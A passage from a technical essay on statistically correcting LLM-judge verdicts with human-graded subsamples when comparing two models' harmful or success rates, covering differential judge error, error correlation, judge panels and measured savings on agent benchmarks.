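The correction cancels, leaving the judge's raw gap, and the human grades have no effect on the comparison. Each flagged share equals the harmful rate minus the average judge error, so

Z̄_B − Z̄_A = (H̄_B − H̄_A) + (Ē_A − Ē_B).

The last bracket is the bias. In the example, the average judge error is −3.5 points for A and −6.2 for B, so the bias is 2.7 points. The bias does not depend on n. Even if people graded all 4,000 answers, the pooled correction would be exactly −4.85 points, the estimates would be 8.65% for A and 11.35% for B, and the gap would still be 2.7 points. The result would look plausible because the average of the two rates would be correct.

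A cruder method, which uses the human grade where there is one and the judge's verdict everywhere else, with no correction, is slightly less biased than the pooled correction. With 5% of the pool graded, its bias is 95% of 2.7 points, or about 2.6, and it shrinks as people grade more. Mozer describes this bias as larger than that of the pooled correction, but it is smaller according to the formulas in the paper's appendix.

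An evaluator who pools the grades only if the judge's average error appears to be the same for both models must first estimate the difference between the two average errors, which is the same quantity that separate corrections remove. A subsample too small to estimate this difference well is also too small to show that it is negligible. When people have graded both models' answers to the same prompts, pooling saves no work, so the evaluator has no reason to do it.

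### Reusing the judge's error rates

Adding model A's average judge error to model B's flagged share gives the wrong answer when the models' harmful rates differ, even if the judge misses the same fraction of harmful answers and wrongly flags the same fraction of harmless ones for both. Sharing a correction this way is more attractive when a developer has human grades only for A and wants to evaluate a new model B, or a later version of A, without paying for more. In the running example, the average error is −3.5 points at A's harmful rate of 10%. If B's rate is 30%, the same judge misses more harmful answers and has fewer harmless ones to flag wrongly, so its average error on B is only −0.5 points. It flags 30.5% of B's answers, and adding A's average error gives 27%. The evaluator would report a gap of 17 points when the true gap is 20.

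The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem by using the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, which need not change when the harmful rate does. For B, it gives (0.305 − 0.05)/0.85 = 30%, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the method for this reason. In a simulation from the paper, the judge's error rates stayed fixed while the true rate in the human-graded data moved away from the rate in the test data. This biased the difference estimator but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The advantage depends on the judge being equally likely, given the human grade, to flag an answer in both datasets, an assumption the paper states.

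Fiedler shows that the tuned estimator leads to the same place if the evaluator tries to share human grades between models. Using A's grades to estimate B's rate gives

estimated rate for B = h̄_A + λ(Z̄_B − z̄_A).

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the gap between their flagged shares is J times the true gap. With a shared correction, the estimate is then unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so λ can no longer be chosen to reduce variance. In the running example, the variance-minimising weight for one model is 0.655, but a shared correction requires a weight of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. With a J of 0.2, the weight would have to be 5.

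When both models share one set of error rates, the false-positive rate cancels and the estimated gap is

(Z̄_B − Z̄_A)/J.

Division by J restores a real gap that the judge's mistakes have shrunk. It also enlarges any false gap that differential error has created. If A's error rates are applied to B, the bias is

(B's harmful rate × difference in true-positive rates + B's harmless rate × difference in false-positive rates)/J.

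In the example, B's false-positive rate is 0.03 higher than A's and 90% of B's answers are harmless, so the raw gap of 2.7 points becomes 3.2 after correction. If the judge's J on A's answers were 0.3, the same difference in false-positive rates would produce a false gap of 9 points. Grading more of A's answers would not remove this false gap, because it would only make the estimates of A's error rates more precise. Random error also grows as J falls, because the part of the variance that comes from the judged answers is proportional to 1/J².

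To check whether the models can safely share a correction, Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This requires human grades for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing, at least until the evaluator has established that the judge is stable. Even equal values of J don't guarantee that sharing is safe. If the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates were both 0.03 higher on B's answers, J would be 0.85 for both models, but the shared correction would still produce a gap of 3.5 points between two equally harmful models.

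Fiedler simulated this effect with a true gap of 5 points between the models. In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model and gradually higher for the second. Once the two J values differed by 0.3, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. The tuned estimator, which used separate human-graded answers for each model, kept close to 95% coverage throughout.

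### A comparison that changed sign

Fiedler then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The answer key replaced human graders, so the true scores were known. The goal was to estimate Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge received each model's reasoning without its final answer and assessed whether the reasoning led to the correct option. A random third of the questions formed the labelled set for the corrections, and the rest formed the test set.

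On the 717 biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted 60% of Qwen's wrong answers and 65% of Gemma's. Its J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which made it almost useless for grading Gemma's answers.

| Method, with Mistral Large as judge | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True gap on the test set | +4.8 points | |
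| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned estimator, separate corrections, half the labelled set | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| Tuned estimator, separate corrections, full labelled set | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and applying the same correction to both models made the error much worse. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33, so the formula accounts for almost all of the table's worst result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but dividing by a J near zero left an interval more than 100 points wide.

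The tuned estimates had the right sign but were about 10 points too high. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, they were +13.7 and +13.3. Only one of the four intervals, which began at +4.2, included the true gap, and it barely did. These errors matter because the method's main appeal is that it is unbiased.

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many random splits of the questions, but Fiedler used one split. The four intervals' failures are also not independent, because all four intervals use the same labelled questions, and the tuned estimator gives little weight to the verdicts of a judge this poor. For Gemma 3 and Mistral Large, Fiedler's formula gives a weight of about 0.08, so the estimate of Gemma's accuracy is little more than its score on the labelled questions. If those questions happened to suit Gemma and not Qwen, every version of the estimate would be too high.

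The estimates for the individual models fit this explanation. With the full labelled set, the tuned estimator put Gemma at 80.6% and Qwen at 66.5%, while their test-set accuracies were 76.6% and 71.8%. Errors of 4 and 5 points are not unusual with 239 labelled questions, but these were in opposite directions, so they added up in the estimated difference between the models.

The intervals were also somewhat too narrow. They were meant to cover the true gap on the test set, which depends on how the questions happened to be split. Fiedler calculated them by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the labelled and test questions within the one split. When the judge has almost no weight, this leaves out the chance variation in the test set's true gap, so with a labelled set half the size of the test set, the intervals should be about 1.2 times as wide. Even at that width, both full-set intervals would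 lie above +4.8, and the Mistral Large estimate would be nearly three standard errors from the true gap.

Bad luck is therefore a possible explanation for the biology result, but not a fully satisfying one. Repeating the random split several hundred times would test it. If the average estimate were near the true gap, the biology result would be an unlucky draw. The WMT experiment did repeat its sampling, and its corrected intervals remained reliable. In the other three subjects that Fiedler reports, mathematics, law and engineering, all 12 tuned intervals contained the true gap. The biology case does show that an unbiased correction can't make a comparison reliable when the judge is poor and the labelled sample is small, because the evaluator is then relying on the human grades alone, with all their sampling error.

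The shared correction can mislead even when the judge seems to treat both models alike, as the mathematics results show. For both judges, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction estimated it at −8.9 points with Mistral Large and −5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. With separate corrections and the full labelled set, the tuned estimates were −0.7 and −0.4.

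In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts gave a gap of +2.5 points between the two models, close to the true gap of +2.6, but only because its errors nearly cancelled. It overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. The other judge was much closer on each model's accuracy but put the gap at −4.0 points. One accurate raw comparison is therefore weak evidence that the same judge's next comparison will be accurate.

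### High agreement does not prevent false positives

Researchers who rely on a judge because it agrees well with people often run a significance test on its raw verdicts. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. They usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05, so only 5% of comparisons between equal models should give a false positive.

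Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations with judges of varying bias and noise. For yes/no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk of a false positive but did not remove it. About 37% of the tests gave a false positive at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on a common scale. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was greatest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on most of the usual measures. This is probably because a judge with little random noise agrees more closely with people, but its remaining bias is easier to detect in a test.

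In the running example's case of differential error, the judge's kappa with people across both models' answers is also "substantial" on the same scale, at about 0.69. Yet the two models are equally harmful, and if the judge's noise on the two answers is independent, a test on the raw verdicts would find a significant difference between the models in nearly 80% of repeated pools of 2,000 prompts. The comparison depends on whether the judge errs differently on the two models, which kappa doesn't show because it measures only how often the judge errs.

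Arawjo found a real example in essays by American students learning English. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays on four topics, and each essay received their average score. On 30 essays per topic, the judges agreed substantially with trained raters (weighted kappa = 0.66). A test on the judges' raw scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). Neither the trained raters' scores for all the essays (p = 0.47) nor the corrected test (p = 0.31) showed a significant difference. The judges' main errors were overrating one topic by 0.15 points on the five-point scale and underrating another by 0.06. When Arawjo redrew the human-graded sample 300 times, the corrected test gave a significant result in 5% of the draws, the expected rate when there is no real difference.

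Differential error can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a feedback tool, one of which wrote more plainly and was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gave longer answers higher scores, and the plainer version wrote shorter ones, so the difference in raw scores was −0.08, even though the judge's agreement with the human grades was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). With 15 human-graded items, each graded for both versions, the corrected estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction did not require knowing that the judge favoured length.

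## How correlated judge errors change the variance

The precision of the paired estimator depends on how much D − G, the human difference minus the judge's difference, varies from prompt to prompt. This variation depends largely on whether the judge makes the same mistakes on both models' answers.

### Signal and noise in a verdict

The judge's average verdict is its false-positive rate (FPR) on harmless answers and its true-positive rate (TPR) on harmful ones. Since J is the difference between these rates, every verdict equals

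Z = FPR + J × H + ε.

The noise ε (epsilon) is the verdict minus the judge's average verdict on answers with the same human grade. In the running example, a harmless answer has ε = 0.95 if the judge flags it and −0.05 if it doesn't. A harmful answer has ε = 0.10 if the judge flags it and −0.90 if it misses it. The noise has variance 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on harmless answers and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on harmful ones. With 10% harmful answers, its overall variance is

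σ² = 0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0518.

Suppose first that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Subtracting A's verdict from B's removes the false-positive rate:

G = J × D + (ε_B − ε_A).

The quantity that the subsample has to average is therefore

D − G = (1 − J) × D − (ε_B − ε_A).

Each noise term has variance σ², and their covariance is r_eps × σ². If the noise is also unrelated to D, the variance is

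Var(D − G) = (1 − J)² Var(D) + 2σ²(1 − r_eps).

The first term arises because J is below 1, which means the judge shrinks real differences. In the running example it is only 0.15² × 0.09 ≈ 0.002. The second term is 0.1035 × (1 − r_eps), so almost all the variance comes from noise unless the errors on the two answers are very highly correlated.

An evaluator should measure r_eps from ε, not from the raw judge errors H − Z. A raw error contains the term (1 − J) × H, so raw errors on two answers are correlated whenever the human grades are. The difference is negligible for the running example's judge, but a judge with a true-positive rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 would have raw errors correlated at 0.10 even if its noise on the two answers were independent.

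### Shared mistakes cancel

Both models give harmless answers on 1,710 of the 2,000 prompts. The judge wrongly flags 5% of these answers as harmful. If its mistakes on the two models are independent, it flags both answers on about four of these prompts and exactly one answer on about 162. Those 162 prompts show a false difference between the models, and they are nearly as numerous as the 180 prompts with a real difference.

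Now suppose some prompts mislead the judge whichever model answers. For example, any helpful answer to a question about medication doses may be full of alarming words. If false alarms on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the judge wrongly flags both answers on about 45 of the 1,710 prompts and exactly one on about 81. It makes as many mistakes as before, but a double false alarm leaves G at zero, which is correct, so there are half as many false differences.

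The table gives the result for the whole example, with 100 human-graded prompts. People alone have a standard error of 2.9 points.

| Error correlation, r_eps | Variance of untuned estimator, compared with people alone | Standard error, untuned | Best weight, λ | Standard error, tuned | Paired efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 29% more | 3.3 points | 0.43 | 2.3 points | 1.57 |
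| 0 | 17% more | 3.2 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 1.63 |
| 0.15 | equal | 2.9 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 1.74 |
| 0.22 | 8% less | 2.8 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 40% less | 2.3 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 2.26 |

With independent errors, the judge makes the untuned comparison less precise, even though it made the untuned estimate of one model's harmful rate more precise. The human variance is 0.09 in both cases, but a comparison includes the noise of two verdicts instead of one. The value 0.22 is the median Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* for pairs of AI agents doing web tasks.

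The untuned estimator beats human grading when Var(D − G) is below Var(D). Rearranging that condition gives

1 − r_eps < J(2 − J) × Var(D)/(2σ²).

The right-hand side is 0.85 in the running example, so the break-even point is r_eps = 0.15. For any judge, the best weight at the break-even point is exactly one half. This is because the variance is a quadratic in λ, symmetric around its minimum, so the weights 0 and 1 give equal variance only if the best weight is midway between them. An evaluator who expects a best weight below 0.5 should therefore not use the untuned estimator.

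When errors are negatively correlated, a mistake on one answer makes the same kind of mistake on the other less likely. This adds false differences and raises the variance. But a yes/no judge with few false alarms can't have a strongly negative correlation. In the running example, r_eps can't fall below about −0.13, largely because false alarms on two harmless answers would coincide on only 0.25% of prompts by chance, so a judge that avoided every such coincidence would add few false differences.

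### Similar models leave less variance to remove

The outcome correlation r has the opposite effect. When both models have the same harmful rate,

Var(D) = 2 Var(H)(1 − r).

When two models fail on the same prompts, Var(D) is small, so human grading alone is precise. The judge's noise, however, does not shrink. The next table holds r_eps at 0.22 and varies only r.

| Outcome correlation, r | Standard error, people alone | Standard error, untuned | Standard error, tuned | Paired efficiency factor |
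|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 points | 2.8 points | 2.4 points | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.32 |

The untuned estimator has a standard error of about 2.8 points in every row, because nearly all of that error comes from the judge's mistakes. At r = 0.8, the estimator's variance is 2.3 times that of human grading, and the break-even error correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.66. This case matters because developers often compare a model with its immediate successor, and the two are likely to fail on many of the same prompts.

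The tuned estimate can be precise even when the efficiency factor is low. It is most precise in the bottom row, where the judge contributes least. If r were 1, both models' answers would have the same human grade on every prompt, so D would always be zero and the judge could only add noise.

### The paired efficiency factor

Li combines the two correlations in one formula. The tuned estimator's efficiency factor is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between D and G. Under the assumptions so far,

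Cov(D, G) = J Var(D) and Var(G) = J² Var(D) + 2σ²(1 − r_eps).

Putting these into the factor and subtracting 1 gives

τ_D − 1 = J² Var(D) / [2σ²(1 − r_eps)],

where τ_D is the factor for the comparison. This is the variance of the signal in G divided by the variance of the noise. The factor for one model, τ_L, has the same form:

τ_L − 1 = J² Var(H)/σ².

Subtracting one model's verdict from the other's multiplies the signal variance by 2(1 − r) and the noise variance by 2(1 − r_eps). The result is Li's Proposition 3:

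τ_D − 1 = (τ_L − 1) × (1 − r)/(1 − r_eps).

In the running example, τ_L is 2.26. With r = 0.5 and r_eps = 0.22, the paired gain is 1.26 × 0.5/0.78 ≈ 0.81, so τ_D is 1.81. A judge helps a comparison as much as it helps a single estimate if r and r_eps are equal, and less if r is larger, meaning that the models' failures overlap more than the judge's mistakes do. Gao and colleagues express the gain as the share of human grades that a metric saves at equal precision. For a large pool, this share is ρ², or 1 − 1/τ_D. A factor of 1.81 therefore saves 45% of the human grades, and a factor of 1.63 saves 39%.

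The best weight also changes, from 0.655 for one model to 0.52 for the comparison at r_eps = 0.22. An evaluator who tuned the weight for each model separately and then subtracted the estimates would get a variance about 5% higher than necessary. This excess would grow with r, because the best weight for the comparison falls as the models become more alike, while the one-model weight stays the same.

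Economists derived the same ratio of correlations for survey data. Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared the earnings that people reported to a US government survey with payroll-tax records for 1976 and 1977. Assuming errors are unrelated to true earnings, about 82% of the variation in men's reported earnings for 1977 was real, but only 65% of the variation in the change between the two years was. A person's true earnings are similar in both years, so subtraction removes most of the real variation. The reporting errors also partly cancelled, because they had a correlation of 0.40 between years. If the errors had been independent, only about 53% of the variation in changes would have been real, according to the paper's variance estimates.

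Psychologists long distrusted gain scores, the difference between a person's results on a test before and after some treatment. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that the usual formula for their reliability assumes independent errors on the two tests. If something pushes both results in the same direction, the formula makes gain scores look less reliable than they are. An evaluator who assumed that a judge's errors on the two models were uncorrelated (r_eps = 0) would underrate the judge in the same way.

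Li's short formula also assumes that the two models have equal outcome variances and equal noise variances. If they don't, the evaluator can replace 2σ²(1 − r_eps) with the variance of ε_B − ε_A and calculate Var(D) directly. If B's harmful rate is 3%, A's is 10%, and the correlations are still 0.5 and 0.22, this general version gives a factor of 1.63, while the short formula with the average of the two one-model gains gives 1.54.

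A less obvious assumption is that, given an answer's human grade, the judge's verdict on it does not depend on the grade of the other model's answer. The judge would then catch harmful answers from A equally often whether or not B's answer to the same prompt was harmful. This assumption may fail, because harmful answers could be subtler on prompts where only one model gives one. Li examined 1,106 attempts by four AI agents at web tasks, which experts had marked as successes or failures. Automated judges accepted 21.8% of failed attempts when the other agent in the comparison had succeeded, but only 13.0% when both had failed. The Youden index was 0.55 on tasks where the agents' results differed and 0.67 on the rest. Some of this difference may come from mistakes by the expert graders, which are more common on tasks where the results differed.

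Only prompts where the human grades differ contribute signal to G, so the relevant J is the one measured on those prompts. The gain is proportional to J², so if the noise were the same, using 0.67 instead of the correct 0.55 would overstate the gain by nearly half. Calculating the correlation between D and G directly avoids this problem, but the formula is still useful for planning and for understanding why that correlation is high or low.

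### When the error rates differ between models

The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Unequal rates can raise or lower the variance, separately from the bias that the correction removes. In the table, the models are equally harmful, with r = 0.5 and r_eps = 0.22, and the judge's rates on A's answers stay at 0.90 and 0.05.

| Judge's error rates on B's answers | Judge's raw gap, B minus A | Variance of untuned estimator, compared with people alone | Paired efficiency factor |
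|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on A's | 0 points | 8% less | 1.81 |
| False-positive rate 0.08 | +2.7 | 13% more | 1.63 |
| False-positive rate 0.02 | −2.7 | 29% less | 2.08 |
| True-positive rate 0.60 | −3.0 | 19% more | 1.45 |

False-positive rates of 0.08 and 0.02 on B's answers bias the raw gap by the same amount in opposite directions. After correction, a judge with the 0.02 rate gives a more precise comparison than one with the same error rates on both models, because it makes fewer errors in total. The size of the bias is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge will help after correction.

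Without differential error, the evaluator would hardly need the human grades to tell which model is more harmful. Li shows that a test on the judge's verdicts for N prompts would then have the same power as a test on human grades for N × ρ² prompts. In the running example that is about 890 prompts, whereas the tuned estimate from 100 human-graded prompts is equivalent to human grades for about 181. But the evaluator needs human grades for both models to confirm that the error rates are equal.

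A judge's error rates on two models often differ. Li had three LLM judges assess code changes by 35 versions of a coding agent, with software tests as the reference. The judges accepted changes that failed the tests 21 to 26 percentage points more often when they came from the more capable half of the agents than when they came from the other half on the same tasks. This association among publicly released agents doesn't show that greater capability caused the false acceptances, but it suggests that an evaluator should expect different error rates when comparing a model with a stronger successor.

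### Errors that several judges share

The correlation r_eps concerns one judge's errors on two answers. Researchers also use the term "correlated errors" when several judges make the same mistakes, and when a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Each affects a comparison differently.

| Where the shared errors occur | Effect on the judge's raw gap | Effect on the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
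| One judge, on both models' answers | Less noise | Lower variance |
| Several judges, on the same answer | More judges don't remove the shared bias | More judges lower the variance only a little |
| The judge and one of the graded models | Bias, usually in that model's favour | No bias on average, but often higher variance |

An evaluator might hope to reduce noise by averaging the verdicts of several judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine LLMs from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey sampling, in which k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation:

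effective votes = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges the evaluator adds, where φ is the correlation between judges' errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

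Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Pairs of judges from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. On this task the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

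A panel of judges could improve the difference estimator. If the judges are equally accurate and their noise has correlation φ, averaging their verdicts divides the noise variance by the effective number of votes. With a correlation of 0.39 in their noise on the difference between two answers, nine judges would raise the running example's paired factor from 1.81 to about 2.8. Nine independent judges would raise it to 8.2.

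In a comparison, though, the effect of averaging depends on why the judges agree. If a confusing prompt leads every judge to flag both answers, subtraction removes that error, and averaging may work better on the remaining noise. If every judge penalizes one model's style, neither subtraction nor averaging removes the error. Kohli's correlation is for single items, so it doesn't show which case is more common. In Li's coding comparisons, averaging three judges raised the paired factor only from 1.084 to 1.145. The gain above 1 grew by a factor of 1.7, which the formula also gives for three judges with a correlation of 0.39.

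Judges with very different designs can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and a second judge cannot replace the human-graded subsample.

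The evidence on panels comes mostly from classification tasks and rubric scores, and the correlation may differ for judgements of harm. Kohli chose items with a wide range of human disagreement, so some of the "errors" were on questions that people found ambiguous. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

### Errors the judge shares with the graded model

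A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept the resulting mistake. To measure how often this could happen, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

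The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Part of this pattern would appear even without differential error, but some judges gave an additional advantage to models from their own provider. This additional advantage is differential error, and it biases comparisons between a model from the judge's provider and one from another provider.

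In a safety test, the equivalent would be a judge and a model that both fail to recognise some kind of dangerous advice. The judge's true-positive rate would then be lower on that model's answers, as in the last row of the table on differential error. In that row, the judge catches only 60% of B's harmful answers, so B looks 3 points safer than an equally harmful A. The correction removes this bias, but the paired factor falls from 1.81 to 1.45 because the verdicts on B are less informative. Kim and colleagues recommend using ground-truth data to calibrate the error rates for each combination of judge and model.

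A shared developer is not a reliable sign of such bias between a judge and a model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used three LLMs as judges and also tested those same models. Its comparisons between models changed little, relative to the variation between repeated runs, when a single judge replaced the panel. In Li's web tasks, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of the 14 same-family differences were statistically significant, which is compatible with little or no favouritism.

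A judge can also appear to favour its own developer's model for another reason. Li compared two customer-service agents on retail tasks, one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude on an automatic check of each task's outcome, but 17.8 points higher when the judge was GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The agents' written policy forbade calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, but the outcome check ignored it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of the cases where it rejected a successful Claude conversation, but never when it rejected a successful GPT-4o conversation. Another OpenAI judge, GPT-5 mini, favoured Claude.

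A judge may also rate answers from its own model family higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, cites earlier work showing that a simple difference in scores can mix bias with real quality. Human grades separate the two, because the judge error H − Z includes only the difference between the human grade and the judge's rating.

### A judge that reads both answers

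So far the judge has graded each answer separately. An evaluator could instead show the judge both answers to a prompt and ask which is more harmful. The judge then produces G directly: +1 if it names B's answer, −1 if it names A's and 0 for a tie. The difference estimator is still unbiased, because the earlier proof applies unchanged.

The two models' human grades differ on only 180 of the 2,000 prompts. Suppose a judge must name a winner on every prompt, and it always identifies the harmful answer on those 180 but picks at random on the other 1,820. The variance of G is then 1, the squared correlation between G and D is 0.09, and the efficiency factor is only 1.10. The untuned estimator would have about ten times the variance of human grading. Even though this judge never misses a real difference, it would save almost no human grading, because its random choices on the other prompts would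 obscure the real differences.

A judge with a constant preference does better than one that chooses at random. If it named A's answer on all 1,820 prompts where the two answers don't really differ, its raw gap would be an absurd −91 points, but the factor would be 2.10. The preference shifts nearly every G by the same amount, so the correction can remove it while adding little variance. The correction can't remove the variance that random choices add.

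Judges avoid ties when they see two answers together. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open-weight LLMs pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style, such as how assertive they sounded. The models called a tie on 2% to 7% of the pairs when judging side by side, and gave equal scores on 85% to 93% when scoring each answer separately. If the running example had these tie rates, the judge caught every real difference and its remaining choices were random, the factor would be about 1.1 for side-by-side judging and between 1.6 and 2.5 for separate scores.

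Style also influenced side-by-side judgements more than separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons and 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. If one model is consistently more assertive, a judge's preference for assertiveness produces differential error, most of which the correction can remove. If style varies from prompt to prompt in both models, the judge's style preferences produce noise.

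An LLM judge's forced choices between answers can be unstable when its scores show no clear difference in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges compared the same answers repeatedly and also scored them separately. The average scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, but the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated.

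Some of this noise comes from the order of the answers, since many LLM judges favour either the first answer or the second. Randomising the order stops this preference from biasing the raw gap but turns it into noise. It is better to run each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Tripathi and colleagues did, though this doubles the number of judge calls. A judge that chose purely by position whenever the answers were equally harmful would then return zero on all those prompts.

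The evaluator can also show the judge both answers but ask for a separate yes/no verdict on each. This could help if reading the answers together leads the judge to apply the same standard to both, because its mistakes become more alike and r_eps rises. It could hurt if the judge exaggerates the contrast, so that one answer looks worse because the other looks good, and r_eps falls. Theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, but the evaluator can try both formats on human-graded prompts that won't be used for the correction and choose the format whose G correlates more strongly with D.

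## How much human grading judges have saved in measured comparisons

With r = 0.5 and r_eps = 0.22, the running example's judge saves 45% of the human grades a comparison needs. Savings in real comparisons have been much smaller. On average, judges would have saved about 23% of the grading in a comparison of web agents, 8% for coding agents and 4% to 7% for customer-service agents. For translation systems, the best automatic metrics would have saved 9% to 19%.

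### Web tasks and coding issues

The 1,106 expert-graded web attempts that Li studied come from AgentRewardBench, a public collection covering 300 tasks. Four agents made the attempts, with success rates ranging from 17% for Llama 3.3 to 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen automated judges, 14 of them LLMs, assessed the attempts. The four agents form six pairs, so the 15 judges provide 90 comparisons.

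The coding data come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported issue in an open-source program. Li used the patches (proposed fixes) that the 35 versions of the coding agent had submitted for 250 issues. The three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each issue and patch but could not run the code. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions to compare, such as the agent running on GPT-5 and on GPT-5.1.

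For each pair, Li repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks, revealed both agents' reference grades on them (expert labels or software test results), and calculated a 95% interval for the gap over the whole pool. The table gives the results, with interval widths for samples of 80 tasks.

| | Web tasks | Coding issues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference grades | Experts' labels | Software tests |
| Outcome correlation, r | 0.46 | 0.615 |
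| Median correlation of judge and reference, one agent | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Median correlation of judge and reference, paired differences | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mean efficiency factor, one agent | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Mean efficiency factor, paired differences | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Interval width, reference grades only | 15.8 points | 14.9 points |
| Interval width, untuned estimator | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| Interval width, tuned estimator | 13.8 | 14.2 |

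The tuned estimator narrowed the interval by 13% on web tasks and by 5% on coding issues. In a large pool, a factor of 1.30 means that 80 human-graded tasks with a judge give as precise an estimate as 104 without one. With the coding judges' factor of 1.08, 80 graded issues are equivalent to only about 87.

The untuned difference estimator was worse than ignoring the judge in both datasets. It raised the variance by about 24% on web tasks and 77% on coding issues, based on the squared ratio of the widths. The three widths imply a best weight of roughly 0.4 for the web judges and 0.25 for the coding judges. Both are below one half, the weight at which the untuned estimator is only as precise as human grading alone.

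The correction improved the accuracy of the intervals more than it narrowed them. With 80 graded tasks, about 94% of the tuned intervals in each dataset contained the true gap, close to the intended 95%. With 20 graded tasks, about 90% did. Intervals from the judges' raw verdicts contained it in 77% of the web comparisons and 80% of the coding comparisons.

Those raw verdicts would have misled developers about some upgrades. In eight of the 60 combinations of coding judge and version pair, the verdicts showed a significant improvement where the software tests were inconclusive. In one of these pairs, both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the later one used a high-effort setting and newer agent software. The estimated change was −0.4 points based on the tests (interval −5.2 to +4.4) and +9.6 points based on GPT-6 Sol's verdicts (interval +3.2 to +16.0).

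Li also tried oversampling tasks on which the judge gave the two agents different verdicts. This gave intervals of 14.6 points on web tasks and 15.0 on coding issues, no narrower than those from the tuned estimator with a plain random sample.

### Why judges saved less on code

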